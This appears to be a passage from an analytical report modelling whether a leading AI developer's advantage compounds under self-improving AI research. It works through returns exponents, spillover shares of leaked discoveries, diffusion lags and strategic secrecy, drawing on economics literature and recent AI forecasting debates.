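| Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | 1.03 (0.39 to 1.30) |

Most of the central values are close enough to 1 that a lead changes slowly. Suppose the leader starts 10 percent ahead and the follower's knowledge then grows about a thousandfold, which takes a little over six years if it triples every year. The lead ends at 5 percent with the chess estimate, 13 percent with Tadepalli's and 67 percent with the estimate for language models.

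### How strongly AI feeds back so far

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so one percent more efficiency may raise research effort by less than one percent. If it raises effort by m percent, then p = φ + m · λ, and p exceeds 1 only when r · m exceeds 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate this condition from current data. They set r to 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Raising the score by one unit takes about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, therefore, a model that scores one unit higher must raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

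Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent per unit. The score rose by 16 units between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent, and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies from the start of that period didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 units is 9 percent per unit. This makes m about 0.6 and, with λ at 0.5, p about 0.8. At that value of p, a lead would shrink slowly even without leaks.

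The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa uses the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce to argue that the gain for individual researchers is above twofold. A twofold gain would be only 4 percent per unit.

Two other considerations could reverse the result. The estimated rate of 9 percent is an average over 16 units, so it doesn't show any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last 8 units, the recent rate would be 19 percent, well above the threshold. The threshold is also lower if algorithms improve faster. With Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain each year rather than a threefold one, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would be about 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues' finding that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining is therefore weak evidence that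 p is below 1.

### Bottlenecks

The returns exponent can also change as AI improves. It rises as AI takes over more research tasks and falls if something else becomes scarce.

Compute for experiments is the most studied candidate. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Better-designed experiments might need fewer chips, but developers may still have to test ideas at large scale. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, AI labour can make up for fixed compute, and p approaches φ + λ. If σ is below 1, compute caps research effort however many AI researchers there are, and p falls towards φ. An explosion would then need φ to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible because research by people alone would be explosive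 too.

They estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies shifted their spending towards it. In the baseline version this implies a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute are easy to substitute for each other. A second version counts the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. These experiments become more expensive as the models grow, and the estimated σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that experiments are a hard bottleneck.

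The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and much of the wage and compute data involves guesswork. Whitfill and Wu also assume that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction was constant but not one third, the estimates would change little, but if it changed over time, both could be wrong.

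In an invented example of how a bottleneck changes p, φ is 0.7, λ is 0.6 and σ is 0.5. AI labour L and compute C combine into effort of 2 / (1/C + 1/L). Compute is fixed, and labour grows in proportion to knowledge.

| AI labour relative to compute | Extra effort from 1% more labour | Returns exponent p |
|---|---|---|
| one ninth | 0.9% | 1.24 |
| equal | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| nine times | 0.1% | 0.76 |

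The leader's growth accelerates until AI labour matches compute, then slows. The ratio gap between the two developers widens at first, then narrows because the leader reaches this bottleneck six months before the follower and slows down first.

AI may also help with only part of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes, each using half the compute, and AI improves only one. Even an infinite improvement in that process can only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of limited gain a "growth spurt". They expect such spurts because AI probably helps most where results are easy to check, such as making a given model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of models.

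Training compute could also matter, because some discoveries are worth more in larger training runs. A developer with fixed training compute couldn't get their full benefit, so past data, collected while training compute was growing, would overstate r. Davidson (2026) accepts this argument in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* but judges the effect small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training compute doesn't grow enough in that time to inflate the figures much.

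Good data may be scarcer than ideas. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public methods and each year's public datasets. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. AI systems that are good at designing models might therefore speed up progress less than expected, unless they are also good at producing and filtering data.

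### Signs of acceleration in 2026

If p has risen above 1, growth should be speeding up. The most striking evidence comes from Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

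Faster progress doesn't by itself show that p is above 1, because the growth rate of K also contains C^λ. More research compute speeds up growth at any p, and more training compute lowers the loss without any new discovery. gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before the break. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described the model that followed, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the break happened because a backlog of ordinary human work and unused compute took effect together. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but regards it as the explanation that others must beat.

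Broader measures, such as ECI, don't show the same break in trend as OpenAI's loss data. A METR note of 5 December 2026, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), offers the hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss also leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

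ECI does show earlier accelerations. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then improved at a steady rate. nostalgebraist suspects that both sped up because they trained models to reason, which Anthropic did at scale later than OpenAI, and not because AI agents helped with research. Epoch AI also finds that capabilities accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, although one of its four measures shows no acceleration.

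A constant p above 1 would make growth accelerate continuously, so a single increase followed by steady growth looks more like a growth spurt. Anthropic also overtook OpenAI, which can't happen if two developers follow the same equation with equal compute. Something else must have differed between them, such as their compute or the productivity of their research.

Better evidence exists inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers.

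## The spillover share: how much leakage keeps a rival level

Anthropic kept evidence out of METR's assessment because it could have helped other developers. Leaks of such information can keep a lead from compounding even when p is above 1. Each developer receives a share s of the other's discoveries, but the leader gains less because the follower makes fewer discoveries and they add proportionally less to the leader's larger stock. For two developers with equal research compute and no diffusion lag, a formula gives the value of s at which leaks exactly cancel the leader's research advantage.

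### Deriving the critical share

Suppose p = 2, the follower has 100 units of usable knowledge and the leader has 101. If the follower discovers 100 units a year, the leader discovers 1.01² times as many, or about 102. The table gives their growth rates at that moment.

| Yearly growth rate | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| From own discoveries | 101.0% | 100.0% |
| From leaks at s = 0.2 | 19.8% | 20.4% |
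| Total at s = 0.2 | 120.8% | 120.4% |
| From leaks at s = 0.4 | 39.6% | 40.8% |
| Total at s = 0.4 | 140.6% | 140.8% |

When the spillover share is one third, both developers grow by 134 percent and the ratio between them stays the same. Below that share the leader grows faster and the ratio gap widens, as it does at 0.2, while above it the follower grows faster and the gap narrows, as it does at 0.4.

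For any p and s, the growth rate of the ratio gap is the leader's growth rate minus the follower's:

θ · C^λ · [K₁^(p−1) + s · K₂^p / K₁ − K₂^(p−1) − s · K₁^p / K₂]

If we write R for the ratio gap, so that K₁ = R · K₂, this becomes

θ · C^λ · K₂^(p−1) · [R^(p−1) − 1 − s · (R^p − 1/R)]

The factors in front of the brackets are always positive, so the sign of the expression inside the brackets determines whether the gap widens. The term R^(p−1) − 1 is the leader's research advantage, as in the case without leaks. The part after s is the follower's advantage from leaks.

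At *parity*, where both developers have equal usable knowledge, R is 1 and the expression in brackets is zero. Two equal developers therefore stay equal at any p and s, as long as nothing disturbs them. To see what a disturbance does, let one of them get ahead by a small fraction x, so that R = 1 + x. For small x, R^n is approximately 1 + n · x. The leader's advantage is then (p − 1) · x, the follower's is s · (p + 1) · x, and the brackets contain

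x · [(p − 1) − s · (p + 1)]

The lead shrinks if this is negative, which is the case when

s > (p − 1) / (p + 1)

The right-hand side is the *critical spillover share*. It contains p + 1 because a leader that is 1 percent ahead makes p percent more discoveries, so the follower receives p percent more spillovers than the leader does and adds them to a stock that is 1 percent smaller.

The critical share is 0.04 at p = 1.08, 0.2 at p = 1.5 and one third at p = 2. The equivalent condition on p is p < (1 + s) / (1 − s), so a share of 0.2 keeps two developers level at any p below 1.5.

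These thresholds are fairly low. The central estimate of p for language models, 1.24, gives a critical share of 0.11, and the top of the estimate's range, 1.34, gives 0.15. If AI contributes to research only by supplying more researchers, p stays below 2 and the critical share stays below a third. A later section covers the evidence on whether actual leakage exceeds these values.

Neither θ nor C appears in the formula. Giving both developers more chips or better staff makes the gap change faster, but it can't turn a shrinking lead into a growing one.

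### Closing, joint acceleration and a growing lead

The next table starts with a 10 percent lead and a share of 0.2. It shows the lead after the follower's knowledge has grown 10-fold, 100-fold and 1,000-fold.

| Returns exponent | 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| p = 1.2 | 6.2% | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| p = 1.5 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| p = 2 | 23% | 55% | 122% |

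When p is below 1, the lead would shrink even without leaks, and leaks make it shrink faster. Both developers' percentage growth slows as they advance.

When p lies between 1 and the threshold of 1.5, the result is *joint acceleration*, in which both developers' rates of progress rise with no growth in outside inputs while the ratio gap between them closes. At p = 1.2, once knowledge has grown 32-fold, both developers' percentage growth rates have doubled and the lead has halved. In this range, research feeds on itself strongly enough to speed up progress but not enough to widen the lead, so self-improving AI need not favour whoever starts first.

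Above the threshold, the leader's research advantage outweighs the spillovers and the lead grows, but the spillovers still keep it much smaller. At p = 2 with no spillovers, a leader that starts 10 percent ahead reaches infinite knowledge when the follower's has grown only 11-fold. With a spillover share of 0.2, the same leader has only 2.2 times the follower's knowledge after the follower's has grown a thousandfold.

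The same threshold applies to leads of any size. When p is above 1, the follower's advantage from leaks rises faster with R than the leader's research advantage does, so a spillover share large enough to close a 1 percent lead also closes a tenfold lead.

Leaks make joint acceleration faster in this model, since each developer near parity progresses at 1 + s times the speed it would manage alone. But they don't cause the acceleration, because growth slows at any s when p is below 1. Burtsev models spillovers differently and finds that sharing can cause acceleration. In one simulation, three developers with strong exchange accelerate together, although none could alone. They go from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years in a scenario where laboratories are closed and their capabilities diverge. Burtsev chose the inputs for illustration,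 and the scenarios differ in more than openness, so the comparison demonstrates a mechanism and isn't a forecast.

### Why the lead stays below 1/s

A growing lead doesn't grow forever. Suppose s is 0.2 and in some year the leader makes 1,000 discoveries while the follower makes 10. The leader gains 1,000 + 2 = 1,002 units and the follower gains 10 + 200 = 210, so the leader gains 4.8 times as much. If the follower discovered nothing, the leader would gain five times as much, which is the maximum because the follower gets a fifth of whatever the leader finds.

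The ratio gap therefore falls if it is above five, and it can't rise past five if it starts below. In general, it can't settle above 1/s.

Where it does settle depends on p. Setting the brackets in the formula to zero at p = 2 gives

R + 1/R = 1/s − 1

For s = 0.2 the right-hand side is 4, and the solution is R = 3.73. In the earlier example with p = 2 and s = 0.2, the ratio rose from 2 to 2.16 in one step, and it would keep rising toward 3.73. A ratio that started at 5 would fall toward the same value.

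| Spillover share | Upper bound 1/s | Settles at, p = 1.25 | Settles at, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 8.3 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.05 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 3.73 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 1 | 1.77 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |

These are long-run values, and at a plausible p they take a very long time to reach. With p = 1.25 and a share of 0.05, a 10 percent lead eventually becomes an 8.3-fold one, but it is still only about 27 percent after knowledge has grown a thousandfold. The bound also gives a follower little protection when s is small, since a rival twenty times as efficient could win most contests.

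### How fast the gap closes

To compare cases that grow at different speeds, it helps to measure the gap against the growth of knowledge instead of against the calendar. Near parity, both developers' knowledge grows at the rate θ · C^λ · K^(p−1) · (1 + s). Dividing the growth rate of the ratio gap by this gives the change in a small lead for each percent that knowledge grows. The logarithm of the ratio gap, which for a small lead is nearly the same as the lead itself, changes in proportion to

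K^(p · (1−s)/(1+s) − 1)

Without spillovers, the exponent is p − 1. A spillover share of s therefore affects a small lead exactly as multiplying p by (1 − s)/(1 + s) would. For a share of 0.2, this factor is two thirds, so a small lead holds at p = 1.5, as it would at p = 1 without spillovers.

| Returns exponent | Small lead without spillovers | Small lead at s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | halves when K grows 4-fold | halves when K grows 2.8-fold |
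| p = 1 | holds | halves when K grows 8-fold |
| p = 1.2 | doubles when K grows 32-fold | halves when K grows 32-fold |
| p = 1.5 | doubles when K grows 4-fold | holds |
| p = 2 | doubles when K grows 2-fold | doubles when K grows 8-fold |

In the cases where the lead halves, the time this takes varies less than the growth in knowledge it requires. Suppose knowledge is now growing at a rate that, if sustained, would triple it in a year. The lead then halves in about 15 months at p = 0.5, 23 months at p = 1 and 27 months at p = 1.2. The 32-fold growth required at p = 1.2 comes quickly because progress accelerates, whereas at p = 0.5 progress slows as the lead shrinks.

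Spillovers greatly reduce the leads calculated from the earlier estimates of p. After the follower's knowledge has grown a thousandfold, a lead that began at 10 percent and had no leaks ends at 5 percent with the chess estimate, 13 percent with Tadepalli's and 67 percent with the language-model estimate. With a spillover share of 0.2, the same leads end at 0.6, 1.1 and 2.9 percent. Uncertainty about p, which seemed decisive without spillovers, therefore matters much less when a fifth of discoveries leak.

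The absolute difference in knowledge keeps growing even while the ratio approaches 1, as long as the leader discovers more than the follower and s is below 1. Each year the leader gains (1 − s) · (D₁ − D₂) more units than the follower.

### The lead in months

Without spillovers, a clock-time lead stays fixed at every value of p. Any spillover shrinks it if p is above zero. Suppose the follower reaches K = 100 today and the leader reached it six months ago. Each makes the same discoveries of its own at that level. But the follower now receives spillovers from a leader above 100, while the leader received them from a follower still below 100. The follower therefore gains more from spillovers than the leader did and passes through that level faster.

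This holds above the threshold too, where the ratio gap is growing. At p = 2 without leaks, the follower's curve became infinite six months after the leader's. With a constant share and no lag, both become infinite on the same date, because the follower receives a fixed fraction of an unlimited flow of discoveries. With a share of 0.2, the leader ends up at 3.73 times the follower's level, and its lead in time approaches 2.73 times the time remaining before that date. It is about 2.7 months ahead with a month left, and about 2.7 weeks ahead with a week left.

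The leader's lead in months can shrink while its efficiency advantage grows, so an observer who tracked only the months would wrongly conclude that the follower was catching up in efficiency. If compute is equal and constant, a shrinking lead in months is evidence that something leaks, but not that enough leaks to keep the two developers level.

### Unequal leakage

One developer may publish its methods while the other keeps them secret, or lose more staff to its rival. Let the secretive developer leak 10 percent of its discoveries and absorb 50 percent of the other's, with equal research compute. The ratio of their knowledge settles where it equals the ratio of their yearly gains:

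R = (R^p + 0.5) / (1 + 0.1 · R^p)

At p = 0.5 the solution is 1.55, so the secretive developer ends 55 percent ahead, whereas equal leakage would bring the two level at the same p. Developers with equal knowledge no longer stay level, because they now gain different amounts.

The advantage grows with p, from 2.24 at p = 1 to 6.3 at p = 1.5 and 8.9 at p = 2. Its upper bound is now one divided by the share the leader leaks, or 10 here. At p = 1, the advantage is simply the square root of the ratio of the share the leader absorbs to the share it leaks, √(0.5/0.1).

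None of these values depends on who starts ahead. With p = 1 again, suppose each developer makes discoveries at a yearly rate of half what it already knows. If the open developer starts with 200 units and the secretive one with 100, the secretive developer draws level after about 2.3 years and then overtakes. When two developers have the same equation and equal compute, neither can overtake the other, so unequal leakage is one possible explanation when a real developer overtakes its rival, as are differences in compute or staff skill.

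Secrecy slows the growth of the developer that practises it. At p = 1, if both developers leak 50 percent, each eventually grows at 1.5 times the rate it would manage alone. If one cuts its leakage to 10 percent, both end up growing at only 1.22 times their solo rate. The weakened rival makes fewer discoveries, so the secretive developer has less to absorb. It gains a lead of 2.24 but grows about 18 percent more slowly than it would have if it had kept leaking 50 percent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether it cares more about being ahead or about how fast its models improve.

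### Where the spillover share comes from

Economists have long written spillovers this way. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) model two competing manufacturers. A firm's cost of making one unit falls by its own research plus β times its rival's, where β lies between 0 and 1. This sum has the same form as own discoveries plus s times the rival's. But cheaper production doesn't make a firm better at research, so their model has no counterpart to p and a lead can't compound.

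Their model does include a decision that the AI equations leave out. Each firm first chooses how much research to pay for and then how much to produce. When the firms compete at both stages, each one's research is proportional to

(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

where b measures how steeply the price falls as output rises, and γ how expensive research is. At β = 0 and at β = 1 the denominators are equal, while the numerators are 2 and 1. With full leakage, therefore, each firm does exactly half the research it would do with none. Its costs fall by just as much, because it gets the other half from its rival.

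If AI developers reacted like this, research compute would fall as the spillover share rose, and both developers would progress more slowly than the AI equations predict. The critical share would stay the same, though, because it doesn't depend on compute as long as both cut back equally.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin also find that firms which set their research budgets jointly do more research than competing firms when β is above 0.5. Above that value, one firm's research raises the other's output, a benefit that a competing firm ignores and a joint budget takes into account. They describe their own analysis as "very partial", and it covers only one round of research, so it can't show whether one firm pulls away over time.

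### Countries with and without shared knowledge

The question of whether a lead lasts comes from work on international trade. Rivera-Batiz and Romer (1990), in *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth*, argued that two similar economies can permanently raise world growth by trading more goods or exchanging more ideas. Devereux and Lapham (1993), in *The Stability of Economics Integration and Endogenous Growth*, examined that model when only goods cross the border. They found that, except by coincidence, one country ends up doing all the research and the other specialises in manufacturing. Wälde (1995), in *Transitional dynamics, convergence and international capital flows*, explains that both countries keep doing research only if their stocks of knowledge are identical when trade begins.

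Grossman and Helpman (1990), in *Hysteresis in the Trade Pattern*, illustrate this mechanism with two countries of equal size that differ only in past research. Researchers' output is proportional to the knowledge accumulated in their own country, which corresponds to p = 1 and s = 0. When wages are equal, inventing a product costs less in the country with more knowledge, and the product earns the same profit wherever it was invented. Investors therefore pay for research only in that country, and its cost advantage widens. Grossman and Helpman regard purely national knowledge as an extreme assumption and expect reality to lie between that and a common world pool.

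In the AI equations, where each developer so far keeps a fixed amount of research compute, p = 1 and s = 0 would leave the ratio gap unchanged. In the trade models, the lead compounds because research effort isn't fixed. Workers stay in their own country, but investors pay for research only where it is cheaper, and the other country's workers turn to manufacturing. The trade models therefore show that a lead can compound without p being above 1 if resources follow success, so they aren't evidence that p is above 1. A later section covers how resources follow success.

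Countries of different sizes can also diverge. Feenstra (1990), in *Trade and Uneven Growth*, finds that when knowledge doesn't cross borders, opening trade permanently slows the smaller country's creation of new products and temporarily speeds up the larger country's. The published version, Feenstra (1996), points out that many models in which trade makes growth rates converge depend crucially on knowledge spreading along with goods.

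When sharing is partial, the outcome depends on the form of the spillover. Wälde considers a country whose knowledge is its own discoveries plus a fixed fraction of the other country's, and expects growth rates to converge. That fraction is the spillover share, s. With p = 1 and a fixed research effort, this model gives the AI equations exactly, and the formula for the critical share shows that any s above zero is then enough, as Wälde expects. But Wälde expects a growing lead if foreign knowledge has diminishing returns or arrives late. Feenstra also suspects that a small and slow flow of knowledge would not keep unequal countries growing at the same pace.

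A small flow can be too weak to matter in practice. At p = 1 and s = 0.01, the two developers converge, but if they triple their knowledge every year, a small lead takes about 32 years to halve.

### Duplicated discoveries

The equations count every leaked discovery as new to the developer that receives it. If each developer has already found half of what reaches it, a share of 0.2 has the same effect as a share of 0.1, which is just below the critical value for p = 1.24. Measures of leakage that count every method that reaches a rival, including those the rival already had, would therefore make a lead look more fragile than it is.

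Duplication is probably lopsided, however. A follower that works through the same problems in the same order will mostly rediscover what the leader found months ago. The leader then gains nothing from the follower's leaks, while the follower still gains from the leader's. In the formula for the ratio gap, the term for what the leader receives drops out, and the brackets contain

R^(p−1) − 1 − s · R^p

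When R is close to 1, this is approximately −s, so a small enough lead closes at any p, but a large one may not. At p = 2 and s = 0.2, leads below 1.38 close, while larger ones grow or shrink until they settle at 3.62. The outcome now depends on the size of the initial lead, unlike when both developers can use what the other finds.

Real developers presumably fall between these cases, because a follower that tries different ideas will sometimes find things the leader missed. For small leads, then, the two kinds of duplication have opposite effects on the critical share, which could be too low or too high.

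### When secrecy pays

A constant s is harder to defend if developers can choose what to reveal. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models two firms competing on a two-stage project, where neither knows at the start whether the first stage can be solved. In this model, spillovers occur early in the competition and then stop. A firm that solves the first stage early discloses the solution at once, because disclosure secures a reward and its opponent might soon have found the solution anyway. A firm that solves it later keeps quiet, because the opponent may be about to give up, and disclosure would keep the opponent in the race and halve the firm's expected payoff from the second stage.

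The reason for the silence applies only to a race that a discouraged rival can leave, but the AI equations have a more general problem. A spillover share measured while developers publish freely may not hold once a lead becomes valuable.

Suppose p is 1.2 and a spillover share of 0.2 halves a 10 percent lead while knowledge grows 32-fold. If both developers then stop leaking, the lead returns to 10 percent by the time knowledge has grown another 32-fold, so the earlier leakage only delayed the lead's growth.

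The outcome is worse for the follower if only the leader becomes secretive. Suppose p = 1, each developer's yearly discoveries equal half of what it already knows, and the leader still absorbs 20 percent of the follower's discoveries. The ratio gap then rises by 0.1 every year without limit. The bound of 1/s depends on the leader's leakage, so a leader that can stop its leaks can remove it.

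## The diffusion lag: why faster progress weakens spillovers

A leader can also exceed the bound of 1/s without reducing leaks if its discoveries reach the follower late. The models so far assume that leaked discoveries arrive immediately. In practice, the follower has to hear of a new method, work out the details and build it into its own training runs. The leader keeps improving in the meantime, and the faster it improves, the less the old discovery adds by comparison.

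### Discounting for the delay

With a diffusion lag of τ years, the follower receives today a share of what the leader discovered τ years ago:

growth of K₂ now = D₂ now + s · (D₁ from τ years ago)

The leader's equation changes in the same way. Let G be the factor by which yearly discoveries grow in a year. On a steady growth path, usable knowledge grows by the same factor, and discoveries τ years ago were smaller than today's by a factor of G^τ. The equation becomes

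growth of K₂ = D₂ + s · G^(−τ) · D₁

This is the equation without a lag, except that s · G^(−τ) has replaced s. That quantity is the *effective spillover share*.

Suppose half of all discoveries leak to the follower after six months, and the leader now discovers 100 units a year. If that rate triples every year, it was 58 six months ago, so the follower now receives 29 units a year. If the rate grows 100-fold every year, it was 10 six months ago, so the follower receives only 5, even though half of all discoveries still leak.

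The table gives the effective share for s = 0.5.

| Yearly growth | 1-month lag | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 10-fold | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 100-fold | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Six months is a plausible order of magnitude, since Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models trail American ones by several months or more. (A gap in performance isn't the same as the lag of a single discovery.)

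Lags of this length mattered less in slower fields. Caballero and Jaffe (1993), in *How High Are the Giants' Shoulders*, estimated from patents that knowledge took one to two years on average to spread, and that technology was becoming obsolete at about 12 percent a year by 1990. At that rate, an idea keeps roughly 80 to 90 percent of its value over the lag. When efficiency triples every year, the same lag leaves only 11 to 33 percent of the spillover share.

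### How fast is too fast

The ratio gap shrinks when the effective share is above the critical share, (p − 1)/(p + 1), and compounds when it is below. At p = 1.2 the critical share is 0.091. With s = 0.5 and a six-month lag, the effective share is 0.5/√G, where G is the annual growth factor, so the gap compounds once growth exceeds about 30-fold a year. With the same s and lag, this threshold falls to about 22-fold at p = 1.24 and about 6-fold at p = 1.5.

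Giving both developers more chips can now affect whether the gap widens or narrows, as well as how fast, because more research compute raises G, which lowers the effective share.

For p above 1, the limit is only a local approximation, because growth is accelerating and any value of G holds only at a given moment. Discoveries also grow faster than knowledge. At p = 1.2, a 30-fold rise in discoveries corresponds to a 17-fold rise in knowledge.

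Running the equations forward solves both problems. Suppose p is 1.2, s is 0.5, the lag is six months, knowledge is initially tripling every year and the leader is 10 percent ahead. The lead shrinks to about 3 percent over three and a half years, while knowledge grows roughly 500-fold. The lead then widens, returning to 10 percent a little over a year later, by which time knowledge has grown more than a million-fold. An observer in the third year who looked only at the lead would see it shrinking steadily and have no reason to expect the reversal.

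If p is 1 or less, a lag can't reverse the outcome, because any positive share is enough to close the gap. But the lag does make catching up slow relative to progress. At p = 1, with the same share and lag, a small lead halves in 15 months when knowledge triples every year and in 17 months when it grows 100-fold a year. Knowledge grows about 4-fold over those 15 months and about 600-fold over those 17. Without a lag, the lead would halve in less than three months at 100-fold growth.

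### The pure copier

Some followers do no research of their own and get every advance late. *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) describes such a case. Nelson and Phelps were interested in why better-educated farmers adopted new techniques sooner. In their first model, the technology in use is the best that was available some years earlier, and more education shortens the delay.

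For an AI developer that copies everything after τ years,

K₂(t) = K₁(t − τ)

The lead in time is always τ, but the ratio of the leader's knowledge to the copier's is G^τ, which rises with the yearly growth factor G. With a six-month lag, the leader has 1.7 times the copier's knowledge at 3-fold yearly growth, 3.2 times at 10-fold and 10 times at 100-fold.

### The argument for unlimited divergence

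If p stays above 1 and the lag stays fixed, the ratio gap eventually grows without bound, whatever share of discoveries leaks:

- With p above 1, growth keeps accelerating, so G eventually passes any given value.
- As G rises, s · G^(−τ) falls towards zero, even if s is 1.
- The critical share is a fixed positive number, so the effective share eventually drops below it, and any lead that remains begins to widen.
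- The old bound of 1/s no longer contains the lead. It becomes G^τ/s, which itself rises with G.

Without a lag, both developers' knowledge becomes infinite on the same date at p = 2, and the ratio between them stays finite. With a lag, the leader's knowledge becomes infinite before its most recent discoveries reach the follower, so the follower's knowledge is still finite on that date and the ratio is infinite.

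Taken literally, the argument requires a lag of only one day. But a one-day lag matters only if knowledge multiplies within a day, so the argument is of practical interest only if progress keeps accelerating until the actual lag matters.

The leader's own research has a delay too, since new models take time to train. Burtsev shows that, because of this delay, the effect of an extra improvement can grow by no more than a certain factor per development cycle, however much research a developer does. It therefore can't grow arbitrarily fast unless the cycle gets shorter. If all of AI's help with research arrives with such a delay, growth can still accelerate, but no curve becomes infinite in finite time, and the ratio gap takes longer to become extreme. A follower whose diffusion lag is as long as the leader's development cycle is about one generation of models behind. If the cycle shortens and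 the lag doesn't, the follower falls several generations behind.

As discussed earlier, some estimates of p are above 1 and others are below it. The rest of the argument depends on whether copying stays slow, whether the leader keeps its best models to itself, and how much progress remains.

### Does copying speed up too?

The effective share depends on the lag multiplied by the growth rate, which is the amount of progress made during the lag. If AI speeds up copying exactly as much as discovery, this product doesn't change, so neither does the effective share.

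For a while, diffusion can speed up by less than progress does and still keep the effective share above the critical one. Going from 3-fold to 100-fold yearly growth raises the continuous growth rate 4.2 times, so a six-month lag would have to fall to about six weeks to keep the effective share at 0.29. But at p = 1.2 and s = 0.5, any lag below about 4.4 months keeps the effective share above the critical one. If the continuous growth rate were 100 times today's, the lag would have to be less than six days to do the same.

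In his 2019 argument for lasting leads, Kokotajlo assumed a nearly fixed lag because people would still work in companies and governments and use much the same internet. He said he wasn't particularly confident and would like to see the question studied in depth.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, starts from the opposite expectation. It asks whether the country leading in AI could come to produce more than 99 percent of the world's output. In its toy model, each economy's growth is proportional to the square of its output (p = 2 with no spillovers), so the largest economy pulls away. The essay names the copying of technology as one of the most serious objections to this result. It tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

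In the LessWrong comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo replied that the leader might not need to make any such effort. He argued that foreign engineers would still need about as long as before to take apart a new product, understand it and use its ideas in their own factories. If the leader's economy progresses 100 times faster than normal, those ideas would be obsolete by then. Davidson answered that copying is design with extra clues, such as the finished product, so if AI makes designing from scratch 100 times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much.

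Kokotajlo was thinking of a follower with human engineers, and Davidson of one with its own AI. Once this was clear, Kokotajlo agreed that copying might speed up almost 100-fold if both sides had similarly capable AI. That left the intermediate case, in which the follower has AI that is six months behind.

For that case, Kokotajlo used *AI 2027* as a rough guide. When the leader's algorithmic progress in the scenario is 100 times the normal speed, a project six months behind doesn't yet have AI that matches the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that a six-month lead in such a scenario would mean about a million-fold difference in effective compute, which might amount to 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster. He accepted that copying could plausibly be too slow to counter such an advantage.

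This conclusion depends on the size of the lead and on a very fast scenario, which Kokotajlo himself calls an "extremely unconfident best guess". A follower that is only slightly behind has AI almost as good as the leader's, so its copying should speed up almost as much as the leader's research. A fixed lag is therefore least plausible for small leads, which are the ones the critical share describes. It is more plausible for large leads, because the follower's AI is too weak to shorten the lag, so the same two developers could converge from a small initial gap and diverge from a large one.

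Nelson and Phelps had another reason to doubt a fixed lag. They thought the delay should depend on how profitable the unused techniques are. When progress is fast, six months of uncopied discoveries are worth more, so a follower has more reason to copy them quickly. In Nelson and Phelps's second model, the follower adopts technology at a rate proportional to the gap. Suppose we set the constant of proportionality so that the ratio gap is 1.7 at 3-fold yearly growth, which corresponds to a six-month lag. At 100-fold growth, the lag shrinks to less than four months, but the ratio gap still grows to 4.1, compared with 10 for a fixed lag.

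AI may not shorten some parts of the lag at all. Suppose a six-month lag consists of three months in which the leader reveals nothing, two in which the follower works out the method and one in which it trains a model. If AI makes the follower's work ten times faster, the lag falls only to 3.3 months, three of which are due to the leader's secrecy.

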